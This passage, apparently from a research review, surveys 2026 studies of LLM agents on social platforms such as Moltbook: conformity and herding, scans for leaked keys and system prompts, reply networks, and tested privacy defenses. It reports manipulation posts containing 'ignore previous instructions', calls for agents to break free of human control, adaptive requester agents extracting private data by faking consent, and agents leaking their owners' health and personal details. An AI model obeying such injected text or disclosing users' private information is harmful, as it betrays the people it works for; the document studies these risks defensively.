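An agent on a social network may see only what its own contacts did, rather than a total count that is the same for every reader. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, then asked whether they would share it too. They queried a small model, Mistral 7B, 200 times for each combination of post, contacts and sharers.

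Whether these agents shared a post depended on both the number and the fraction of their contacts who had shared it. Threshold models usually assume that only one of these matters. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, it shared the post 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven contacts had, while agents with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18.

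In the earlier six-agent example, an extra link could either stop a claim or help it spread, depending on the rule the agents followed. When agents follow a mixed rule, researchers have to measure how they respond before predicting the effect of a link. Baumann and Starnini measured these responses and used them to closely predict cascades in simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Predictions that used only the fraction were wrong, with larger errors in networks with hubs.

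A post's content affected sharing most when few of an agent's contacts had shared it. When one of three contacts had shared a post, agents shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82 percent of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23 percent. In a sparse network, the gun post could spread from 1.6 percent of agents to about 73 percent. These rates are probably specific to the setup, since the prompt told agents to maximize engagement and gave them no record of having already declined to share a post.

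### Groups stuck against their own leaning

Agents on a forum can also change their minds as the majority changes. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics ranging from immigration policy to cats versus dogs. In a group of 50 agents, one agent at a time saw a list of the others' current opinions and stated which of the two opinions it supported. Agents did not remember their own earlier answers.

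Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed an S-shaped curve:

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here h is the model's own leaning, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the others are evenly divided, an agent picks the first opinion 60 percent of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided will usually end up supporting that opinion. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, the group can settle at about 96 percent support for the second. At the same β, a leaning above 0.27 would prevent this.

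More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where Gemma 3 27B could get stuck, compared with about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. In one test, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined 50 ordinary agents, who adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 left. For some pairs, a group of fixed agents less than a tenth the size of the ordinary group would be enough to cause such a lasting change. A few accounts that post or vote unusually often might have the same effect, since agents respond to the majority they see.

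De Marzo and colleagues also found that larger models followed the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, although the effect was strong in only one of three families. The song experiment seems to show the opposite, since more capable models herded less, but that trend came largely from reasoning models, and De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. In the song experiment, too, Gemma 3 27B strayed further from its independent judgment than the smaller Gemma 3 12B did. Larger models may respond more consistently to a list of opinions when they have nothing else to consider, whereas agents in the song experiment could also judge the lyrics for themselves.

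### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

Following others does no harm if they are usually right, so it matters whether agents accept wrong answers more readily than right ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four small open-weight models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, saw answers from six invented peers with no reasons given, and answered again.

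| Model | Gave up a right answer when all peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it. Their baseline was a mixed group, in which three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones. Compared with this baseline, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points, from 15.6 percent, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of helpful changes by only 19 points, from 32.7 percent.

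But the mixed group already favored the right answer. Replacing it with six right peers adds three votes for that answer, while replacing it with six wrong peers removes three and adds at least five for one wrong answer. It is therefore unsurprising that wrong peers have a larger effect. The researchers also point out that the questions differ, because the ones a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

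A fairer comparison uses only questions that the models first got wrong. On these questions, the models switched to their peers' answer about 57 percent of the time when all peers agreed on a wrong answer, and 52 to 54 percent of the time when all peers agreed on the right one. These models seem to follow unanimous peers about as readily in either case, so the evidence that they adopt wrong answers more readily than right ones is weak.

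The effect on accuracy depends mostly on how often the peers are right. Suppose an agent is right 70 percent of the time alone, changes its answers at the average rates in the table, and never abandons a right answer that its peers share. Seeing unanimous peers then helps it only if they are right more than about 74 percent of the time. In the voting example, the winning answer was right 84.5 percent of the time, so following it would help. Following the winning answer could easily do harm if someone planted a rumor and cast a few fake early votes.

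Plausible wrong answers are also more persuasive than implausible ones. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) showed GPT-4o mini a single peer's answer, selected using the probabilities the model had given each option. The model switched 48 percent of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice and 29 percent of the time when the peer gave the option the model considered least likely. It was also more likely to switch when it had been unsure, so a believable rumor about something an agent cannot check may be especially persuasive.

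The way a system displays peers' choices also affects how often an agent changes its answer. When Cho and colleagues gave the model only counts or percentages, it rarely switched answers unless more peers disagreed with it than agreed. When they added reasons, it switched more often, even if most peers agreed with it. In one test on difficult factual questions, groups of five agents saw one another's reasons, with disagreeing answers first and a note that each peer had a graduate degree. All five reached the right answer 29 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when the format and order were random. But agents that reasoned step by step without seeing peers reached 23 percent, so some of the improvement probably came from the reasoning.

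## Records from live agent platforms

Researchers studying live platforms usually have access only to public posts. Moltbook is the most studied of these platforms, and most studies cover its first days or weeks, when it was growing fastest.

### Scanning posts for secrets

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched nine days of Moltbook for text that looked sensitive. They found 25,376 "potential security issues" in 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments:

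| What the search looked for | Matches | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 6,128 | 2,119 |
| Environment variables (software settings, which can hold passwords) | 5,818 | 728 |
| Attempts to manipulate agents | 5,105 | 1,605 |
| IP addresses | 3,521 | 193 |
| Internal web addresses | 3,109 | 282 |
| File paths | 1,036 | 397 |
| Access keys for online services | 572 | 101 |
| Hidden instructions | 87 | 58 |

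This kind of search uses pattern matching, which checks whether a text contains certain words or a string of a certain shape but cannot tell what the string is for. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) publish the rules for a similar scan in *The Moltbook Files*. Their rule for access keys is "sk-" followed by 20 to 100 letters, digits, underscores or hyphens. It catches many real keys, but also placeholders that a tutorial might use, such as "sk-your-key-goes-here-123". Another rule flags whatever follows the word "password" and a separator, so "password: never share it" could count as a leak.

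Many of the 25,376 matches are not leaks. About a fifth are attacks, such as posts containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The 6,128 matches for system prompts include mentions of SOUL.md, a file that helps configure an OpenClaw agent. An agent that writes "I rewrote my SOUL.md today" reveals almost nothing, so 6,128 is not a count of exposed system prompts.

One agent, EmpusaAI, produced 8,118 matches, nearly a third of the total. All of its matches were environment variables, IP addresses or internal web addresses. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some operators run automated tools to collect credentials from other agents. The matches could also have a more ordinary explanation. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found groups of near-identical posts that narrate network scans and password-guessing attacks, including commands and target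 addresses. An account that kept posting such text would produce thousands of matches without revealing anything about its owner.

The number of apparent keys depends heavily on the rules:

| Scan | Days covered | Comments searched | Key-like matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 | 0.35 million | 572 |
| Brach and colleagues | 12 | 2.2 million | 48 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 | 6.7 million | 47 |

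The last scan covered about 19 times as many comments as the first but found a twelfth as many matches, so most of the earlier 572 matches were probably not the kinds of keys that the stricter rules detect. Brach and colleagues also found 140 apparent passwords and seven apparent seed phrases, the lists of words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet.

Only Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether the strings worked, for example by sending a key to the service it seemed to belong to. None of the 14 different private keys and service keys worked, so the public record contains no confirmed working key. Another 24 tokens and generic keys, and 55 passwords, appeared with too little context to tell what they might open. Some keys were several days old when the researchers tested them, so an owner could have canceled a real one by then.

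None of this concerns the exposed database that Wiz found, which let outsiders read about 1.5 million keys that agents had never posted.

### Details about owners

Pattern matching works for keys because they have a fixed format, but it would miss a disclosure like "Ana has epilepsy". In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to look for such disclosures. Claude Haiku checked each of the 44,588 posts made during Moltbook's first week by 10,659 agents whose owners had linked an X (formerly Twitter) account. It flagged posts that revealed something about the owner's health, money, location, work, routines or relationships. The researchers then excluded any of these areas that the agent's public profile already mentioned.

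By this measure, 34.6 percent of the agents disclosed something sensitive about their owner. The figure is a share of agents, who wrote about four posts each on average, rather than a share of posts. It counts an owner's time zone or job title as well as a diagnosis. The judge was given only the post, so it could not determine whether a detail was true or whether the owner had agreed to share it. If an owner tells an agent to introduce them by name and profession, doing so is not a leak, even if the profile is blank.

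Luo and colleagues also compared each agent's posts with its owner's posts on X, using 43 features of topic, values, mood and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than expected by chance, but the correlations were small, with a median of about 0.07. Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to disclose something about them, by 1.3 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in resemblance.

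The researchers think agents absorb both the style and the facts while working for their owners. But posts that a person dictated to an agent or wrote directly would also sound like that person and mention their life. Luo and colleagues report that the association remains after tests meant to detect such accounts. Those tests have to rely on indirect signs, because no public record shows who composed a post.

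### Many broadcasters, few conversations

How far a disclosure travels depends partly on who reads whom. Researchers have approximated this with reply networks, in which a link runs from one agent to another if the first has replied to the second at least once. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) describes a reply network from Moltbook's first three and a half days, with 5,981 agents and 70,145 links. Only 0.2 percent of the possible links existed, but a typical pair of agents was three links apart because a few very active accounts connected everyone else. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) mapped 17,417 agents a few days later and found that the top 10 percent received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

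In both networks, highly connected agents mostly interacted with less connected ones. The usual measure is assortativity, the correlation between the numbers of links that two connected agents have. It was −0.21 in Holtz's network. Hou and Ji compared their network with random versions in which every agent kept its number of links but had different partners. Assortativity was more negative in the real network, so unequal activity alone doesn't explain the pattern.

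When one agent replies to another, the other rarely replies back. Holtz found that 19.7 percent of links were reciprocated, while Zhang and colleagues found 4.1 percent and Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3 percent. For comparison, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22 percent for follower links on Twitter and 30 to 60 percent for interactions in other human communities.

The two lowest figures may be somewhat too low. If a crawler misses half of all links at random, it records both directions for only a quarter of the pairs that wrote to each other, and measured reciprocity falls by half. Zhang and colleagues had about a sixth as many comments as Brach and colleagues, who covered only three more days. Zerhoudi and colleagues missed some replies deep in threads, which is where an author would answer a commenter. But even Holtz's figure is below the human range.

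In the spreading models, hubs lower the threshold above which a claim can spread widely, but only if they both receive claims and pass them on. In the earlier example of a ten-agent star, the largest eigenvalue is 3 when the hub and the outer agents read one another. The eigenvalue falls to 0 if the outer agents read the hub but the hub never reads them, and a claim that starts at the hub then reaches at most nine other agents before it stops. A network with strong hubs and little reciprocity should therefore produce wide, shallow bursts more often than long chains.

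Conversations on Moltbook have the predicted shape. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6 percent of threads with comments contain only direct replies to the original post, and 91.4 percent of authors never comment in their own thread. But this isn't a proper test of the prediction, because replies show who wrote to whom, not who read what. An agent can read a post, save a claim from it and repeat the claim elsewhere without leaving any link. An author may also never see the comments on its post.

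The difference between reading and writing matters most for the hubs. In the data from *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), three accounts wrote a quarter of the 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. The most active account wrote 166,624 comments and received 3,021, but thousands of agents could have read its comments, or almost none. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks hubs by betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. An account called FinallyOffline, which describes itself as a culture publication, ranks first. Betweenness also shows only where information could have traveled. Tracing where it did travel would require records of which agent opened which page, and the public data do not include them.

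### Copied text and measured cascades

Copying is easier to observe than reading. Holtz found that 34.1 percent of messages in the first days were exact duplicates of others. The most common templates included advertisements for a "trump-coin" and requests for cryptocurrency. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, 51.2 percent of comments were duplicates, and one appeared 10,637 times.

The copying of these texts looks mechanical, so they probably did not spread as rumors. Holtz compared random pairs of messages that were not exact duplicates and found that only 0.2 percent shared more than half of their words. So agents either repeated a text exactly or wrote something quite different. In the retelling experiments, by contrast, language models usually changed the wording at each step. The 10,637 identical comments more likely came from a script that posted the same text repeatedly than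 from thousands of separate decisions to repeat it.

Of these researchers, only Yee and Koh measured the sizes of cascades. They counted 10,323 cascades, each a set of posts that share a short phrase. Above about 100 posts, cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so cascades above a given size are about 37 times as common as those above ten times that size. A few phrases therefore account for much of the apparent spread.

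Some phrases are far more common than others in any large body of text, so counting shared phrases will give a very uneven distribution even if no agent reads another. A power law would therefore be informative only if each cascade were a real chain of transmission. The method also assigned 97 percent of the cascades to the category of memes and text, 317 to skills and six to behavior. These counts don't show how often agents pass on a factual claim.

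There is even less evidence on how narratives spread. The best-known story from Moltbook is Crustafarianism, an invented religion with a lobster god and five tenets. Zhang and colleagues found that its community had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about one in every 900 posts on the site. They describe the religion as emerging organically, but they did not trace how any agent came to write about it. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) studies the spread of mood rather than claims, and it calls for follow-up work that controls for differences between agents and adds controlled simulations. Without these steps, a cheerful reply to a cheerful post could be mistaken for contagion when the agent that wrote it is always cheerful.

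### Do the agents influence one another?

Li and colleagues argue that agents on Moltbook interact constantly and hardly affect one another. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could calculate how similar two posts are. They then ran three tests on individual agents:

- **Drift.** They split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half and compared the averages. The changes were modest and went in unrelated directions, and agents did not move toward the site's average content. The most active agents changed least.
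- **Feedback.** They took ten posts in a row, picked out the three with the most net upvotes and the three with the fewest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved toward the popular ones. They did so no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores.
- **Interaction.** When an agent commented on a post, they compared its own posts before and after the comment, using windows of about 20, to see whether they became more similar to the post in question. The change was close to zero and looked much the same for random posts from that day.

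Li and colleagues also found no lasting leaders. They ranked agents each day by PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if it gets attention from others with high scores. Only a handful stood out on any day, and these changed from day to day. The researchers then published 45 posts asking for the most influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received a valid recommendation.

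These tests are good at detecting a lasting change in what an agent writes about but poor at detecting a single repetition of a claim, even though one repetition of a leaked diagnosis can be enough to cause harm. Suppose an agent's posts have an average similarity of 0.2 to a post it has commented on. If the agent then repeats that post's claim once, in a new post with a similarity of 0.9, its average over 20 posts rises by only 0.035.

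The interaction test also requires agents that posted dozens of times in less than two weeks, the ones most likely to be running a fixed script. Li and colleagues first removed any post that appeared verbatim more than 1,000 times. This is reasonable if those posts were spam, but it removes the most obvious copying from the data.

Many agents may have shown no response to feedback because they never saw it, which is a simpler explanation than stubbornness. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of the instruction files that Moltbook agents follow. The regular checklist had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts until about 1 March, after Li and colleagues had finished collecting data. If agents didn't see how their posts did, the test cannot show how they would have responded.

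According to a summary by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Manik and Wang examined 39,026 posts and found that about 18 percent contained language urging some action, while toxic replies were rare. Manik and Wang concluded that agents regulate one another. But the rarity of toxic replies is weak evidence for this, because developers train models to be polite. Showing that agents enforce norms would require evidence that they behave differently after others object.

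Zhang and colleagues used keywords to measure objections directly. Among responses to posts they classed as attacks, 7.5 percent warned others or reported the post, 4.9 percent complied, and 17.0 percent discussed it as philosophy. Zerhoudi and colleagues found little sign that such objections have consequences. Of 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 had a downvote, and 97.3 percent had no upvotes.

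The evidence on propaganda is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that the four top-scoring posts on the site were all manipulation, including calls for agents to break free of human control, and that attack posts averaged six times the score of normal ones. However, those four posts, with up to 730,718 points each, account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. Their scores probably did not reflect real approval, because one agent had published working code that exploited a fault in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once, and no post in the later data from Zerhoudi and colleagues has more than 7,858 upvotes.

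Zhang and colleagues looked for four signs of coordinated posting: identical text under different names, numbered names, activity at the same times, and agents replying to themselves. They found at least one sign for 3,734 agents, or 13.7 percent. To measure shared timing, they split the day into ten-minute windows and, for each pair of agents, divided the number of windows in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. The closest pair overlapped in 61 of 64 windows.

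Some of the evidence for this coordination is convincing, such as 141 accounts whose names differ only by a number. Other signs have innocent explanations. For example, two agents on the same schedule will be active at the same time without any contact. The largest case is 2,411 identical posts under 136 names, each containing a command to create a cryptocurrency token called CLAW, but anyone who wanted the token would presumably have had to post the same command. Even where one operator does control many accounts, their similar behavior is not contagion, because the accounts follow the operator rather than one another.

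Toxic text appears to cluster in the posts and comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues labeled by toxicity. They found that only 29.8 percent of toxic comments replied to toxic posts, while 61.0 percent of safe comments replied to safe posts, and they took this to mean that toxicity depends more on the commenter than on the post. But only 3.1 percent of all items were toxic, while 39.2 percent were safe. If posts have roughly the same mix, toxic comments replied to toxic posts nearly ten times as often as chance would predict, and safe comments replied to safe posts only about 1.6 times as often. The topic could explain this clustering, as with the leaks that followed leaks on the simulated forum, since about a third of political items were toxic.

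The clearest influence on Moltbook's agents is the site itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behavior before and after six changes to the instruction files. After the site capped what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, the site added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until the site made it a step in the checklist. These comparisons have no control group, and the site can enforce a cap whether or not agents read about it. Still, they show how thousands of agents can change together without influencing one another.

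The two sides of the dispute are partly compatible. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) suggests that apparent social learning on Moltbook is a short-lived reaction to the text in front of an agent, with no lasting social memory. An agent like that could repeat a rumor in one thread and return to its usual topics in the next. Li and colleagues would record inertia in that agent even though the rumor had spread within the thread.

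### Who wrote the posts?

All of these findings depend on the assumption that the posts show how agents behave. But a person can produce a post in at least three ways. They can dictate it to an agent or run a script that sends prepared text, and before the site repaired its database, they could also write under an agent's name. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the site's first 61 days, says that its data do not show whether an agent is acting autonomously or a person is directing or operating it.

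Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. This is the usual evidence that one person may control many agents, but it mainly concerns accounts that never posted. When Luo and colleagues collected their data on 2 February, only 20,894 agents had written a post, and 85 percent of those had a linked X account. Wiz's ratio therefore does not describe the agents whose posts researchers analyze, though it does show how easily one person could create many agents.

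Timing gives clues about who was behind the active accounts. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, and infer that people prompt most agents by hand. The peaks could also occur because OpenClaw runs on its user's computer, and many people switch their computers off at night. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe an account with 58,995 actions and a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. This is too fast for an agent that reads a page and waits for a model to respond, so the account was probably running a script. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from agents' own behavior and to track the share of autonomous behavior over time.

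Human involvement affects each finding differently. If a person pastes a password into a post, the scan wrongly records it as a leak by an agent. A script that repeats one message will look completely unresponsive in the tests by Li and colleagues, even if real agents are easily swayed. One person with 100 accounts can create what looks like a cascade. Removing suspicious accounts would help, but the filter might also remove the agents that copy others most.

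### Two cases away from Moltbook

Cases elsewhere can be easier to interpret when we know who was involved. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported that Meta's AI, Muse, had given a seller's home address to a buyer. A buyer may need the seller's address after agreeing to collect an item, but not while still asking about the price.

In the other case, someone paid to plant articles about a wristband that did not exist, and in March 2026 AI assistants recommended it. As in the experiment with a simulated web, the planted articles could mislead many assistants separately. If those assistants had then posted their recommendations on a forum, a researcher who saw only the posts could easily have mistaken them for a rumor passing from agent to agent.

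## Tested ways to keep private information from the wrong recipient

Ana's agent revealed her diagnosis on a forum because it had the diagnosis in its context, had no instructions to keep it private, and posted without any check. Developers can address these causes by limiting what the agent can see, changing its instructions, or filtering its messages. The platform can also change what it requests from agents. Changing the instructions is the easiest measure because it requires no new software.

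### Telling agents not to disclose

In half of the controlled runs on the frozen forum, Priyanshu and colleagues told the agent in its system prompt not to disclose private information. The table shows how many posts and replies leaked for three of the seven models:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
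| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |

Each count covers 500 runs. Even with the instruction, GPT-5 averaged about one leaking post per run and GPT-4o more than four. Because these are counts rather than shares of all posts, it is unclear whether the agents wrote more carefully or just wrote less.

The totals combine all five versions of the forum, including the one with no planted disclosures, so they do not establish Priyanshu and colleagues' conclusion that instructions fail under social pressure. GPT-4o would produce the same total if it followed the instruction poorly in every version, whatever other agents had posted.

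Instructions also had a modest effect in the MAGPIE negotiations, where they reduced leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points.

### When agents learn polite ways to hint

A developer can instruct an agent to replace a private fact with something vaguer instead of telling it to say nothing. Wang and Jiang tested this in AgentSocialBench with three sets of instructions. The baseline had no privacy rules. The second set listed what the agent could and could not share, and supplied vaguer wordings for sensitive facts. The strictest set added limits based on how sensitive a fact was, a general table of replacements, and three questions to ask before sharing anything.

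Leakage fell in some situations and rose in others. The baseline figures below are ranges across eight models:

| Situation | Baseline leakage | Change under the strictest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One user's agents coordinate across domains | 40–67% | Fell |
| An agent talks to another person for its user | 21–30% | Rose |
| Agents of different users coordinate | 14–29% | Rose |
| Group chat | 16–30% | Rose |
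| Agents compete, for example for a job | 8–10% | Rose |
| Recipients differ in how close they are to the user | Near 0 | Stayed near 0 |

Average leakage fell from 36 to 32 percent across the first three situations, which involve two parties, but rose from 11 to 13 percent across those with more participants.

Wang and Jiang call the increases an abstraction paradox. An agent without privacy rules might plan a dinner and never mention its user's health. Once it has a polite phrase for the subject, it may write that the user "has some health considerations that affect meal choices". The model judge counts this hint as a partial leak. In each situation, agents under the strictest instructions hinted at 10 to 20 percent of the facts they had previously left out. But under the same instructions, 77 to 93 percent of the facts that agents had stated outright became hints or disappeared.

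Whether total leakage rises or falls depends on the baseline, the share of facts that leaked without the instructions. Suppose the instructions eliminate 30 percent of existing leaks (an invented figure) and turn 15 percent of unmentioned facts into hints. Leakage then falls from 50 to 42.5 percent if half the facts leaked at baseline, but rises from 20 to 26 percent if a fifth did. The two effects cancel out at a baseline of one third. This fits the table, where leakage fell only in the situation with a baseline above a third.

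The leakage rate counts a hint and a full diagnosis equally, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more harm. Some of the new "leaks" may also be agents following their instructions. The benchmark's list of acceptable phrases includes some much like the one about meal choices. Wang and Jiang give conflicting accounts of whether the judge could see that list, and a judge without it could easily mark an approved phrase as a leak.

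The baseline prompt tells agents to be detailed and to share whatever is useful for the task. This probably raises baseline leakage and makes the privacy instructions look more effective than they would compared with a plainer prompt.

In the scenarios in the table's last row, every agent's prompt, even at the baseline, includes how close its user is to each recipient and an instruction to apply the strictest relevant rule when writing to a group. These agents made the right sharing decision 99 to 100 percent of the time, so concrete rules about who is allowed to know what may work better than a stock of polite phrases. But an agent can also score well here by saying little about its user, and explicit rules did not always work. Coordinators that had to keep several participants' information separate still leaked some of it in 6 to 20 percent of participant pairs, depending on the model,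 despite instructions never to do so.

### When the requesting agent adapts

These tests measure how often agents disclose information in ordinary conversation or under fixed pressure. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) used pressure that adapted. One agent held sensitive information about a second party, and a third agent tried to get it. A language model studied the transcripts and rewrote the requesting agent's instructions to extract more, then rewrote the holder's instructions to reveal less, and the process repeated.

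Their main score, leak velocity, is 100 percent if the holder reveals everything in its first action and 0 if it reveals nothing, with later leaks scoring lower than early ones. The researchers ran the search on five scenarios in which little leaked at first:

| Stage | Leak velocity |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions on both sides | 3.4% |
| Requester adapts | 76.0% |
| Holder adapts | 2.5% |
| Requester adapts again | 42.2% |
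| Holder adapts again | 7.1% |

The same instructions that scored 2.5 percent later scored 42.2 percent. A defense that works against a fixed set of requests can therefore fail badly once the requester has had time to study it.

The requesters generally succeeded by pretending to have permission. The strongest defense required the holder to check the sender's identity and get consent directly from the person concerned. Zhang and Yang found it hard to improve the attack further. The defense also worked in 100 other scenarios, where leak velocity was 2.9 to 4.9 percent.

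Both sides mostly ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The final instructions also worked with GPT-4.1, but with three other models they worked little or no better than the previous version. Zhang and Yang suggest that weaker models cannot reliably follow such a detailed procedure. Newer models may do better, though an agent running GPT-5.1 with a live email account accepted a false claim of consent in three of five attempts.

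In the simulations, the person the information was about never consented to sharing it, so refusing was always correct. The leak scores therefore don't measure how often such strict instructions would block a disclosure the person wanted.

### Filtering each message by its recipient

A model instructed to protect private information still decides what to include in its messages. RECONS, a filter built by Ogundoyin and Ikram, checks an agent's output before it reaches another agent, a tool or a memory file.

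Suppose Ana's agent sends the same message to a clinic's booking agent and a car service's agent: "Ana needs to be at 12 Mill Street by 10 on Tuesday. She has epilepsy, and her insurance number is 4471-8820."

1. **Detect.** The filter looks for private values. It uses patterns for items such as account numbers, a program that recognizes names and similar items, and a language model for facts such as diagnoses. Here it finds the epilepsy and the insurance number.
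2. **Decide.** It looks up who may receive each value. The clinic may receive both, and the car service neither.
3. **Transform.** The clinic's copy goes through unchanged. In the other copy, the filter encrypts the insurance number into a different number of the same format and rewrites the text to remove the diagnosis. If three rewrites still reveal the diagnosis, it deletes the words instead.

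The car service receives: "Ana needs to be at 12 Mill Street by 10 on Tuesday. Her insurance number is 9036-2157." That number is an encrypted version of the real one in the same format, so software that expects the format still works, and anyone with the encryption key can recover the original. Blanket redaction would remove the diagnosis and the number from both the car service's and the clinic's copies, so the clinic would not know what the appointment was for.

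Ogundoyin and Ikram tested the filter on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it. Without the filter, 96.7 percent of unauthorized disclosures got through. This is a percentage of the places where a private value appeared in the agents' text, whereas their topology experiment reported a percentage of scenarios.

| Filter | Unauthorized disclosures that remained | Authorized disclosures that survived |
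|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an open-source privacy filter | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted facts | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS with rules for each recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS stops about as many leaks as blanket redaction and preserves far more of what agents are allowed to share. But the preservation figures in the second column come from only 303 authorized disclosures, in 10 of the 405 scenarios. The paper also reports that 0 percent of authorized disclosures survived with no filter, which makes little sense because nothing was removing the values.

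The fixed list, which lets a permitted fact go to anyone, did nearly as well as the rules for each recipient. Checking the recipient prevented about 190 more leaks out of 34,581 and blocked about 18 authorized disclosures. Most of the advantage over blanket redaction therefore came from having any list of permitted facts. The recipient would probably matter more in a collection with many cases like Ana's, where one agent is allowed to know a fact and another isn't.

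### Why better rules cannot fix missed detections

The filter failed to detect 9,657 (95.5 percent) of the 10,116 disclosures that remained under RECONS. The rules apply only to values that the filter has found, so if it overlooks "epilepsy" in the message to the car service, it never checks whether the car service may know. Even perfect rules would therefore reduce the remaining disclosures only from 29.25 to 27.9 percent of the total. In most of the other cases, the filter found the value but could not tell which agent would receive it, for example because the value was in a log.

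Stricter rules can also block authorized sharing. Ogundoyin and Ikram tried withholding a fact from an authorized recipient whenever that recipient had any route to an unauthorized one. In their development data, the rule would have blocked 14 of 17 authorized disclosures, even if the recipient never passed the fact on.

The RECONS filter was worst at detecting unauthorized disclosures when the text was sensitive because of its meaning. It let through 55.7 percent of disclosures of facts such as diagnoses and legal strategies, compared with 23.3 percent for information with a fixed format, such as account numbers, and 17.6 percent for values such as names and addresses. It also missed a larger share of disclosures in the inputs to tools (43.9 percent) than in messages between agents (25.2 percent).

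Some of these gaps are easy to close. Adding a pattern for local phone numbers raised their detection rate from 19.6 to 99.3 percent during development. No such pattern exists for a diagnosis described in ordinary language. A language model recognized 39 of 40 private values in a small trial, but many still got through in the full test. The true number may be higher, because the filter and the evaluation use the same model judge. A hint that the judge misses would pass the filter and not be counted as a leak.

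### Limiting what an agent can see

An agent cannot disclose information it never received. A typical AgentLeak scenario has 29 private fields, and the agent's task needs only three of them. An agent given just those three could not leak the other 26, even if it ignored its instructions and the filters failed.

For Ana, the program could keep "avoid night travel" in the memory file it loads for travel and forum visits, and keep her diagnosis in a separate file for medical tasks. Her agent could still recommend day trains on the forum, but it couldn't give her epilepsy as the reason. Zhang and Yang describe a system called AirGapAgent, in which a separate agent decides what data a task requires. That decision is hard to make in advance. The agent doing the task may fail if it gets too little data. Even if it gets only the data it needs, it can still send that data to the wrong recipient.

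Information-flow labels offer finer control. The program attaches a list of permitted readers to each piece of data, and anything the agent produces from several pieces may go only to readers who are on every list. Suppose only Ana and her clinic may read her diagnosis, while anyone may read a train timetable. After the agent has read both, the program lets only Ana and the clinic read what the agent writes, so it blocks the agent from publishing a forum post.

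This check works even if the agent has paraphrased the diagnosis, because the program tracks the text's source rather than its content. It therefore avoids the detection problem that limits RECONS. But the program cannot determine which input the model used, so it also blocks a harmless post about the timetable. Combining labels with limited access, so that the diagnosis stays out of the context until the agent needs it, would avoid many of these unnecessary blocks.

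FIDES enforces such labels. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, it blocked every policy violation on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in what an agent reads, and it completed more tasks than simpler label tracking did. Those results do not cover cooperative agents that overshare. The check should work for them too, since it does not depend on why the agent wrote the text, but in both cases someone must have labeled the data correctly.

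### What a platform could do

Priyanshu and colleagues propose three measures for forums where agents disclose a lot: system prompts adapted to each community, memory that keeps facts from one setting out of another, and monitoring that detects a run of disclosures before it spreads. They suggest these for future work and did not test them.

Monitoring for runs of disclosures might not prevent many leaks. By the earlier rough estimate, even a monitor that stopped all direct carry-over from one reply to the next would prevent only about 11 percent of leaks on the simulated forum.

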